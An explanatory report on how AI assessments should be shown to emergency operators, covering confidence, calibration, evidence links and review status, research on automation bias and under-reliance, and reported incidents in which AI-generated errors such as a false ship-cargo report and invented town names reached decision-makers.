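# How to present AI assessments to emergency operators: confidence, evidence and review status

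## What emergency operators receive from AI systems

Emergency response often requires decisions based on incomplete information, and AI systems now supply some of that information. A computer-vision program marks damaged roofs on an aerial photograph, a statistical model forecasts a river's height for the next afternoon, and a language model (the kind of text-generating AI behind chatbots) condenses a night of field reports into a paragraph. Each of these products is an *assessment*, a machine-generated statement about an emergency that contains one or more *claims*, each of which can be true or false independently. The *operator* is the person who decides or acts on the assessment, such as an emergency manager, dispatcher, call taker or duty officer.

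Operators want AI tools because they have too much raw information and too few people to sift it. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that when Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, asked officials from 14 US jurisdictions about their most persistent difficulties, they named situational awareness most often. One rural manager spoke of "constantly having to filter through a lot of white noise". In *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research*, Barr, Lesperance and colleagues (2025) report similar comments from practitioners, who said that separate systems leave gaps in what agencies know and when they learn it. An AI assessment saves the operator from sifting the information, but it can also leave out what the operator needs to judge the assessment: how likely it is to be true, what evidence it rests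 on and whether a person has checked it.

### Who decides, and how much time they have

In the United States, where most of the evidence on adoption comes from, people in several places share the authority to act. A call taker questions the caller and codes the incident, a dispatcher chooses which units go, and an incident commander directs the crews at the scene. Staff at the emergency operations centre gather information, find resources and plan ahead so that the commander can attend to the incident. They can also make some decisions, such as opening shelters, within the authority their jurisdiction grants. Coordination between the centre and the commander is difficult enough that a US training course, *Emergency Operations Center/Incident Command System Interface* (2025), is devoted to it. Who may order an evacuation depends on state and local law; often it is an elected official, acting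 on the emergency manager's advice.

In a small county at night, one person may hold several of these roles. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) found that more than half of local agencies have one or fewer permanent full-time employees. Many local directors work part time or hold other jobs, and some are volunteers. Agencies this small may have no analyst, so they may be unable to follow advice to "have an analyst verify the output."

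The time available varies even more than the staffing. In earthquake early warning, sensors near the source detect the first, weaker waves and software sends an alert seconds before the strong shaking arrives. Nobody can review an individual alert in that time, so engineers and officials must decide beforehand how sure the system must be before it sends one. A dispatch takes minutes, so the call taker can ask the caller one more question, and the dispatcher can send one engine and hold the others. An evacuation takes hours to carry out, and a damage survey takes hours or longer, so an operator can usually open the underlying image or telephone someone on the ground. Evacuation is the hardest of these cases because the hours it takes are a reason to start before the checking is complete.

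### The kinds of output and how each goes wrong

A *detection* reports that something, such as standing water, smoke or a collapsed building, is present at a place and time. Detectors can raise false alarms or miss real events, and even when a detector is highly accurate, most of its alarms can be false if the event is rare. *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios* (Domfeh and Dancy, 2025), a review of 51 studies, cites 99 percent accuracy for wildfire detection. Suppose a detector is wrong on 1 percent of images with fire and 1 percent of images without, and that 10 images in 10,000 show a fire. It will flag about 10 real fires and about 100 images with no fire, so roughly ten alarms in eleven are false. A correct detection may also lack information the operator needs. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (SAPEA, 2025), an evidence review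 that a consortium of European science academies produced for the European Commission, gives the example of a satellite image that can show how far a flood extends but not how many people are trapped without safe drinking water.

A *forecast* concerns something that has not happened yet, and a good one includes a probability or a range. A single outcome rarely proves it wrong. If a model gives a 20 percent chance of flooding and the town floods, the forecast may still have been sound, but the model is unreliable if floods follow half of its 20 percent forecasts. Forecasting models learn from past records, so they become less accurate when the climate or the land changes. The response to a crisis can also alter later data.

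A *classification* sorts items into categories, such as urgent calls, relevant posts or destroyed houses. AIDR, a platform that combined volunteers' labels with machine learning to sort crisis tweets, reached an AUC of 80 percent after an earthquake in Pakistan, according to Domfeh and Dancy. This means that, given one relevant and one irrelevant tweet, the system would rank the relevant one higher about four times in five. The number of relevant tweets an operator misses then depends on where someone sets the cut-off. Such misses are easy to overlook because a call in the wrong category just waits further down the queue.

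Summaries by language models fail differently, because they can read just as fluently when nothing supports them. SAPEA warns of "hallucinations", output that sounds plausible but is false. Subtler errors do as much harm, such as dropping a caller's "I think", merging reports about two different streets, or supplying a cause where the sources gave only an effect. SAPEA adds that training on human feedback, which many language models undergo, tends to narrow the range of their output, a drawback in crises where an unusual scenario may be the one that matters.

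A *recommendation* proposes an action. DisasterResponseGPT, a research system that Domfeh and Dancy describe, gives a language model disaster-response guidelines and drafts several plans within seconds for a person to validate. A plan can be wrong even if every fact in it is right, because it also depends on how risks are weighed, such as the risk of moving frail people at night against the risk of leaving them near rising water. In practice, a detector's flag becomes an input to a summary, the summary becomes the basis for a recommendation, and a qualifier such as "possibly" can be lost at each step.

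### Where AI performs well and badly in crises

The SAPEA review, the broadest assessment of AI tools for crisis work, finds them strongest in standardised, data-heavy tasks for recurring hazards such as floods, wildfires and droughts. These tasks include environmental monitoring, early warning, assessing damage from satellite imagery and processing social media. AI weather models have outperformed the best conventional numerical models on global forecasts, including some aspects of extreme events such as tropical cyclone tracks.

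AI systems perform worse when the situation is new, data are sparse or interpretation depends on local context. A model trained on one region's hazards may do poorly in another, a problem known as domain shift. SAPEA's review gives the example of wildfires that move further north than in the historical record. Such errors are dangerous for operators because current models tend to be overconfident, particularly when unfamiliar data have led them into error, so the least reliable assessments can come with high confidence scores. There are exceptions, and the review cites recent progress in predicting rare tropical cyclones.

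Some questions have no settled answer to score an AI system against. Researchers in Burkina Faso ranked communes by social vulnerability using two methods on the same datasets: an established index built on theory and a statistical method that derives its weights from the data. Many communes that ranked as most vulnerable under the index ranked as least vulnerable under the statistical method. An aid planner who saw only one of the maps would not have known that the methods disagreed. SAPEA advises against referring decisions to AI at all when they trade one group's interests against another's.

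The working group produced these findings in a rapid review that took less than six months. It declined to give general maturity scores because it reasoned that a flood model that works in one river basin may fail in another. Its conclusions about language models need the most caution, since it found little literature on their use in crises and drew on general studies of a fast-changing technology.

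### What is in use and what is on trial

Companies sell many AI products that emergency managers could use, but most local offices had no access to any in 2025. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study, counted 1,179 AI-enabled products from 717 companies. Just over half serve disaster response, and more than 40 percent are general-purpose tools with no design specific to emergencies. The RAND team did not observe which products agencies use, and relied mainly on Argonne's 2025 survey data for this. In that survey, 11 percent of local offices and 11 percent of state offices had an in-house AI resource, while 23 percent of local and 58 percent of state offices had access of some kind. Local offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. The RAND team acknowledge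 that access may well have grown since, and offices with access to a tool may not use it during an emergency.

Satellite image analysis and weather forecasting are the established uses of deployed AI systems. Practitioners have adopted language models more informally. Those whom Greenberg and Anderson consulted use them for research, note taking, translation, incident action planning and synthesizing information. Some have an officially approved model, while others use personal accounts and say they enter only public information. One state official uses an internal model to prepare requests for federal disaster declarations in hours instead of days. Managers fear that less experienced staff will miss errors and pass them on as advice. More advanced tools, such as computer vision and incident detection, appear mostly in state agencies, large cities and counties, and national nonprofits.

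Much of the rest is still being tested or has only been proposed. The same workshops produced a list of 40 promising uses, headed by predictive analytics for decision support, but most of the list is best read as a statement of needs. The AI Situation Room, run by the humanitarian organisation iMMAP, is a pilot. *From Data to Decisions* (Pizzini, Rukundo and Chataigner, 2026) describes it as a system of language models that compares sources, generates rival interpretations, assigns confidence levels and states its assumptions, with human analysts at critical stages. This is close to what an operator would want to see. The only evidence so far that it works is a conference abstract by its developers, which reports less cognitive overload and better traceability but gives no measurements.

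Deployment does not guarantee quality either. Developers produced hundreds of diagnostic and predictive models in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the systematic reviews that SAPEA cites judged the vast majority of those they examined to be at high risk of bias. Jensen and colleagues consider it an open research question whether language models can effectively support emergency-management tasks. They also found that 68 percent of the companies they surveyed do not advertise round-the-clock technical help, which may leave many operators with nobody to call when a tool produces an odd result at night.

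### The Mill Road message

In an invented example, a language model sends a county duty officer this assessment at 02:10: "The Mill Road levee has breached. 1,200 residents of Zone 4 should evacuate." The assessment is based on one satellite image flagged by a detector, one emergency call reporting water on the road, and four social-media posts. At 02:31 a field crew finds that the levee is intact and that a blocked drainage pipe under the road caused the flooding.

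The officer at 02:10 sees only two confident sentences and none of that material. The six items contain at most three separate observations, because the four posts all share one video. The caller reported water but did not mention the levee. The detector's flag is a machine output and may be a false alarm. Together, the items are fair evidence of water on Mill Road but weak evidence of where it came from. They do not show how many people live in Zone 4 or that the water would reach them. "The levee has breached" is therefore an *unsupported conclusion*, a claim that the evidence available to the system does not establish, and it would be one even if the levee had failed.

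The message lacks several things that are easy to confuse with one another. *Confidence* is the probability the system gives that a claim is true. *Evidence strength* is how much good, independent evidence supports that probability. Two estimates can have the same confidence but different evidence strength. For example, a 30 percent chance of flooding could be based on decades of river-gauge readings or guessed from a single social media post, and the next phone call could easily overturn the guess. *Calibration* is how closely the system's stated probabilities match how often its claims prove true. If a system is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims to which it gives 70 percent turn out to be true. Operators cannot judge calibration from one message because it has to be measured over many past claims.

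An *evidence link* connects a claim to the exact reading, image, call or passage behind it. With one, the officer could have played the emergency call and heard that the caller mentioned only the road. *Provenance* is the fuller record of where a claim came from and what happened to it before it reached the operator. It would have shown that the four posts were copies of one video. The *review state* is a label showing whether a claim has been checked, by whom and how thoroughly. At 02:10, an accurate label would have shown that no person had checked anything. *Abstention* means declining to state a conclusion because the evidence is too weak. The system could have reported the water without stating a cause.

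Without these things, the officer can only believe or disbelieve the message. Starting the evacuation because of it would be *over-reliance*, the acceptance of machine output that is wrong. The attitude behind over-reliance is over-trust, which is closely related to *automation bias*, the tendency to use machine output instead of looking for information oneself. Weeks later, an officer who remembers Mill Road may make the opposite error, *under-reliance*, and dismiss a correct warning from the same system. SAPEA expects crisis managers to err in both directions. If the 02:10 message had read "water on Mill Road, cause unknown, not yet checked", the officer could have sent the crew, woken the official who could order an evacuation and drafted the warning within the 21 minutes it took to learn that the levee was sound.

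## How operators misjudge machine output

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, the operator misses something because the machine did not report it. In an *error of commission*, the operator follows the machine's output without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. A duty officer who evacuated Zone 4 because of the 02:10 message, without playing the emergency call, would make an error of commission. An officer who trusted the same system to report every flood, and so never looked at a gauge on another river, would make an error of omission. Better wording cannot prevent that error, because the system sent no message about the other river.

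Anyone who tries to reduce over-reliance also has to watch for under-reliance, because almost anything that makes people doubt wrong advice more can also make them doubt correct advice more.

### Following the machine when it is wrong

Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates had to keep a symbol over a moving target with a joystick, watch gauges, and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and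 gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The aid still improved performance over the whole session, with 89 correct responses against 84 without it. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses and students without it about 72. If a warning had led students to ignore the aid, they would have avoided a few errors on the other 12 events but lost about 11 correct responses on these 88.

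The participants were novices in a laboratory where nobody could get hurt, so their error rates do not carry over to a control room. The structure of the task carries over better, because a dispatcher also watches several displays while one continuous job, the call in progress, takes most of their attention. Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study found automation bias in two-person pilot crews too.

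*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues at Georgia Tech, 2016) reports an experiment on evacuees rather than responders. Each participant followed a guide robot in an ordinary navigation task. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the area with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. In further trials, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers found that they could stop participants from following only by having the robot make errors during the emergency itself, and some followed even then.

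The finding that all 26 participants followed the robot deserves caution. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. The participants, many of them young university students, may have guessed that the fire was not real, followed out of politeness, or thought the experiment required it. The more useful result for emergency managers is that people still followed the robot once the alarm sounded, even after it had performed badly in routine conditions.

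Professionals make errors of commission in their own field too. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the chatbot's suggestions for one group, while the other group received suggestions without errors. About 70 percent of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group with the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, even though all the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Of all these tasks, theirs is the closest to a duty officer's work with a language-model summary, because the advice was fluent prose and they could check it against the facts of the case.

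Radiologists did even worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their share still fell from 82 to 46 percent. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to clinical practice because the suggestions were simulated and often wrong. An analyst who grades building damage from aerial images does a similar job and faces the same temptation to confirm the category already on the screen.

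A trial in actual clinics, however, provides evidence against physicians copying a chatbot's assessments wholesale into their notes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The trial leaves open what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment, which is the situation that the laboratory studies create on purpose.

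People may not treat a machine very differently from any other adviser. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues showed 80 faces to 295 people recruited online and asked whether each face was real or synthetic. They put a prediction beside each face, telling one group that it came from an AI system and the other that it came from human judges. Half of the predictions were wrong. Participants agreed with an average of 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones, with no significant difference between the two groups. Their accuracy was 66 percent, compared with 67 percent for people in an earlier study who had no guidance.

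Pearson and colleagues interpret the gap between 30.3 agreements with correct predictions and 17.3 with wrong ones as a sign that people used the guidance strategically. But participants' accuracy without guidance could explain the gap. Someone who is right 67 percent of the time unaided would agree with about 27 of the 40 correct predictions and 13 of the 40 wrong ones without seeing them, which is almost the same gap. The guidance added roughly four agreements in each case, so on these figures participants gave wrong advice about as much weight as right advice. The stakes were low and the participants were not professionals, but some damage-assessment work similarly requires a quick judgement about an image with only a machine's label to consult.

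The participants' accounts of what they had done were unreliable. Those who said they had always used the guidance agreed with only about 50 of the 80 predictions. An agency will therefore learn little about over-reliance on a tool by asking its operators.

### What makes over-reliance more likely

Checking AI output takes time and attention that operators also need for other tasks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI output more often when it is harder to verify independently. At Mill Road, the officer could have checked the emergency call by listening to it, but checking the satellite image required training. Automation might free attention for such checks, but Skitka's students rated the flight task as equally difficult with and without the aid, and they kept the symbol on its target no better with it. She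 gave them all the same workload, so her experiment does not show how quickly errors increase as an operator gets busier.

Time pressure has a clearer effect. Domfeh and Dancy describe experiments by Rastogi and colleagues in which participants disagreed with 48 percent of an AI system's wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds to decide, and with 67 percent when they had 25 seconds. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) cites reviews that found automation bias more common under time pressure, even among highly experienced practitioners.

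A machine's past reliability affects people in less predictable ways. Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 of their 50 suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system. Every radiologist had this good start, so the study cannot show how much it contributed to the later errors. Skitka's students relied on their aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent. Her table shows fewer errors among students who thought the aid had failed more often, although her text describes the opposite relation. Either way, a low opinion of the machine did not reliably lead people to check it.

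Long use of a good aid may also weaken the skill an operator needs to catch its errors. Van Zyl cites a study of endoscopists, physicians who look for adenomas (bowel growths that can become cancerous). After they had worked extensively with AI assistance, their detection rate without it dropped from 28 to 22 percent. The research discussed here includes no comparable measurement for dispatchers or flood analysts, but the mechanism is not specific to medicine. An analyst who no longer reads raw satellite images will find it harder to see when a detector has misread one.

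Emergency operations commonly use shared responsibility as a safeguard, often by having a second person look at the same screen. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs whose members both had to monitor the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of omission and commission as those who worked alone. One reason may be that people hand responsibility to the machine as readily as to each other. In the first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks made more errors of both types, and the correlation with errors of commission was strong, at 0.66.

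A second reader who sees only the first reader's conclusion is even less likely to catch a mistake than Skitka's co-pilots, who had the gauges in front of them. If the duty officer had forwarded the Mill Road message to the official who could order an evacuation, that official might well have assumed that the officer had checked it, even though neither of them had heard the call.

### Ignoring the machine when it is right

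The most direct evidence from live emergency work concerns under-reliance. Copenhagen's emergency medical service used a machine-learning model that analyzed call audio and calculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. Early recognition lets the dispatcher tell the caller how to start CPR before the ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the model's alerts improved recognition in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics who handled real calls over 16 months. Whenever the probability passed a set threshold, the system randomly showed the dispatcher either a conspicuous alert or nothing.

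The model recognized more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognized them faster. Of the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that ambulance staff had not witnessed. The model identified 85.0 percent of these, and the dispatchers identified 77.5 percent. The model took an average of about 1.4 minutes from the start of the call, compared with 1.7 minutes for the dispatchers.

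Showing dispatchers the alerts made little difference. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1 percent) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) without one, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.15). The average time to recognition differed by no more than a couple of seconds. Dispatchers gave CPR instructions in 65 percent of calls with an alert and 62 percent without, which was also not a significant difference. In 22 calls, the model correctly raised an alert but the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest.

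Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts. The 22 calls support that, but the alerts also had little opportunity to improve recognition. The trial compared only arrests that the model had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised nine in ten of those. Even perfect compliance would have added only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 10. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit of two or three points, so it is weak evidence that the alerts had no effect, though it is good evidence that they did not greatly improve recognition.

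Physicians may also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to a language model in addition to their usual reference sources. The diagnostic reasoning of these physicians was not significantly better than that of the other half, who had only the usual sources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Those with access would probably have scored higher if they had adopted its answers, although some may have asked it less useful questions than the researchers did. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomized simulation from 2026, cites later work in which the benefits appear stronger when physicians are trained in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative diagnostic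 procedure.

Physicians accepted errors planted in a chatbot's advice in one trial and gained little from good advice in another. In both trials, they had trouble telling which advice to trust, and whether they trusted it too much or too little depended on whether it was right.

### The effect of repeated false alarms

Dispatchers in Copenhagen had a reason to hesitate, because only 17.8 percent of the model's alerts concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest. They saw more than four false alerts for every true one. When dispatchers concluded on their own that a patient was in cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8 percent of the time. As with the wildfire detector described earlier, most of the model's alerts were false because the event was rare. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7 percent of calls.

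Results from Copenhagen suggest that dispatchers should not ignore such alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response. That is about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest, and 2.7 percent more ambulance dispatches overall. The overall increase is small because dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two thirds of the calls with false alerts. Many of those patients evidently had other serious emergencies. Whether recognising one more arrest justifies 28 extra responses depends on how many ambulances are free, and a service with long queues might reasonably decide that it does not.

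The instructions allowed dispatchers only to ignore an alert or to immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. Asking once more whether the patient was breathing normally would have taken seconds and would not have tied up a vehicle. The trial did not test this, but for any alert that is usually false, a sensible first change is to have operators make a quick check and reserve the full response for alerts that the check does not rule out.

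The trial cannot show whether the false alarms caused the poor compliance, because every dispatcher worked with the same model and the same threshold. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the model also gave no explanation for its alerts, which may have contributed. Shams, in *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, cites Madhavan and colleagues (2006), who found that failures on easy tasks undermine trust and make operators less willing to rely on a system. A false alert on a call in which the supposed patient is chatting to the dispatcher could therefore damage trust more than one on an ambiguous call, though a table of error rates would count them equally.

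Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the system will then miss more real events. Frequent false alarms encourage operators to disregard alerts, while a system that rarely raises a false alarm encourages them to assume that nothing is wrong when there is no alert, which leads to errors of omission. Someone therefore needs to keep watching the gauges when a flood-monitoring system has a high threshold, and operators need a quick way to dismiss false alarms when it has a low one.

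Shams also notes that most research on AI in emergency management consists of concepts, simulations and demonstrations, with little testing in real emergencies. The Copenhagen trial is a rare exception, but it covered one type of call in one city and used a model that predates today's language models.

### Pauses and judging first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the usual starting point for research on ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. It tested *cognitive forcing*, design features that interrupt a quick acceptance of the machine's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, some had to make their own decision before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked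 best, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Emergency agencies should expect operators to dislike these features too, and to try to get around them when they are busy.

In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, 15 extra seconds raised the rejection rate for wrong predictions by 19 percentage points, but a forced pause also delays the response. Copenhagen's dispatchers needed about 100 seconds on average to recognise a cardiac arrest, so the same pause would lengthen that time by roughly a seventh, and nobody may be giving CPR while the dispatcher waits. A pause of 15 seconds, or even several minutes, matters much less for an evacuation decision that takes hours to carry out.

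Rastogi and colleagues propose longer pauses when the AI system's confidence is low and shorter ones when it is high. Domfeh and Dancy report that this policy, combined with explanations, improved the joint accuracy of human and machine. The policy fails when the system is confidently wrong, and SAPEA's review found that current models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. In emergency work, the length of the pause should therefore also depend on how much harm a wrong action would do. The Mill Road message, for example, called for the evacuation of 1,200 people without any indication of doubt.

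Judging first takes longer than a pause, because the operator has to assess the evidence unaided before seeing the system's answer. At Mill Road, the system could have shown the officer the satellite image, the emergency call and the four posts before it showed its own conclusion. An officer who had already written "water on the road, cause unknown" would have noticed at once that the system's conclusion went further. The method suits a decision with six pieces of evidence, but it cannot work for a survey of 40,000 roofs, where the agency uses a detector because nobody has time to look at them all.

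People who commit to an answer first may also keep it when the machine is right. In Pearson's figures, correct guidance raised participants' accuracy from 67 to about 76 percent, and wrong guidance lowered it to about 57 percent. The machine was right half the time, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. If it had been right nine times in ten and people had given it the same weight, those who ignored it would, as a rough estimate, have been seven points less accurate than those who used it. Judging first is therefore most useful when the machine is often wrong or when a wrong action would do serious harm. With a reliable tool and routine decisions, it could make results worse.

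### Explanations and accountability

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations, which should help operators spot bad reasoning, do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. A language model can produce a persuasive reason for a false claim as easily as for a true one. If the 02:10 message had added "because floodwater is visible beside the levee", it would have sounded better founded without being any closer to establishing a breach.

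Reading an explanation also takes time, and that time is wasted if the explanation persuades people whether or not the advice is right. An explanation is more likely to help when it directs the operator to evidence that could prove the claim wrong, such as the recording of the call.

Telling people that they will be held responsible for their decisions seems to achieve little. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said that they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, so it may only show that conscientious pilots are more likely to feel accountable and to check their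 instruments.

The blame operators expect can also affect how they respond to a warning. An emergency manager who expects more blame for ignoring a warning than for an unnecessary evacuation has a reason to follow the machine whatever the evidence. A reprimand after Mill Road could push the same manager towards dismissing the next warning. Inquiries face a further problem, because Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. An automatic record of which evidence the operator opened, and when, is a better basis for a review than the operator's memory.

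### Training on known failures

Telling people to check the machine does little by itself to reduce errors. In the experiment with individuals and pairs, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. She also added the word "Verify" to every instruction for half of the participants. Neither the stricter rule nor the prompt significantly reduced errors. An "AI can make mistakes" label on every summary is much like that prompt, so there is little reason to expect it to work better.

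One form of training did reduce errors of commission. Skitka told a third group about errors of omission and commission, how they arise and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A person can apply the lesson when bad advice appears, but nothing on the screen prompts anyone to remember it when the machine gives no alert. Preventing errors of omission therefore requires a routine that does not depend on alerts, such as checking the main gauges every half hour, which takes staff time even on nights when nothing happens.

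All the physicians whom ChatGPT misled had taken the 20-hour course, so general instruction was not enough to protect them. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped at all. Help at the moment of decision may improve on training alone. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports that AI-trained physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher when they saw accuracy ratings beside ChatGPT's advice. That score combines three cases with planted errors and three without, so it does not show how much correct advice the physicians rejected.

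Skitka did not report how many correct instructions her trained students rejected either, which is the figure an agency most needs before adopting such a programme. A drill in which the machine is always wrong would teach operators to distrust it, and they would appear to improve with every session. A better drill would include the Mill Road message and an equally surprising warning that turns out to be correct, and would score operators on both.

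## Separating supported claims from unsupported conclusions

Even with pauses and training, the operator still has to find the weak point in a message. That is hard when a model's conclusion appears in the same confident prose as a witness's report, and harder after several people have relayed the message. In a recent military intelligence case, commanders apparently acted on a conclusion without knowing that a chatbot had produced it.

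### A false report about a ship's cargo

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report stated that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their account relies on four anonymous sources, and later coverage by other outlets mostly repeated it.

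According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command began by asking a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. If the answer had included a link to the manifest entry, the analyst could have seen immediately whether the entry named the goods or the chatbot had guessed what they were for.

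The chatbot merged open-source information with classified signals intelligence. A merged conclusion may appear in none of its sources, so the analyst needed to know which parts came from the manifest, which from a public source and which from an intercept. The chatbot then stated that the cargo was nuclear-related. It should have labeled that claim as an inference and given its confidence and evidence strength, or abstained. The error was also easiest to catch at this point, because only one person had read the claim.

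The analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. This second use may have added nothing false, but it removed the signs of how the claim had arisen. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. A review status of "drafted with a chatbot, not compared with the manifest" would have mattered most at this step, because every later reader saw only the finished document.

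Officials examined the underlying intelligence when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* places this check shortly before the planned operation. The officials found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the boarding. According to CNN, this took only a closer look at material the military already held, so someone could have made the check before any aircraft took off.

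Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added an interpretation. It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread an ambiguous entry. In the Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the episode, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The case is therefore better evidence of how an unsupported conclusion can spread than of how often this happens, although CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

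### Invented towns and a hurricane graphic

Milder versions of the same failure have occurred in emergency work. In January 2026 the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, with a map that included two towns that don't exist. It gave "Orangeotild" a 10 percent chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the stronger gusts. Mellen (2026), in *‘Whata Bod’*, reports that the agency confirmed a local office had used AI to create the base map. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1332* dates the post to Saturday, 3 January, and the office deleted it on Monday, 5 January, the day the Washington Post asked about it.

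The agency's statement concerns only the base map, so the wind probabilities may have been sound. A former employee told Mellen that agency policy is to label experimental products and that he thought the missing label was an oversight. Such a label would have cast equal doubt on the wind forecast and the town names. Checking each name against an official list of places would have caught the invented ones without casting doubt on the forecast.

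The error in the other case would have been harder to catch, because a local resident can spot a town that does not exist, but spotting this one takes a meteorologist. In October 2026 Grist reported that a county emergency manager in Alabama had used a chatbot to make a graphic about Hurricane Isaias, showing where a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, might threaten the coast. Laura Myers, who directs a public-safety centre at the University of Alabama, heard about it from a meteorologist. She said that the graphic drew attention to the risk in the manager's county, as he wanted, but "was not meteorologically accurate". Her account is second-hand and does not say exactly what was wrong.

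### Why models state more than their sources support

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the text so far. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, argue that this process does not by itself distinguish a statement that the evidence supports from one that usually follows in similar texts. Many accounts of water beside a levee at night go on to describe a breach, so "the levee has breached" is a likely continuation even if no one has seen the levee. A model can also write words such as "because" and "therefore" without having tested a cause.

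Chang and Chang go further and claim that reasoning "is not in the language model". This is disputed, and they acknowledge research that found signs of planning and internal representations of the world in trained models. An emergency agency needs only their narrower point that, whatever happens inside the model, its text does not show which sentences rest on evidence.

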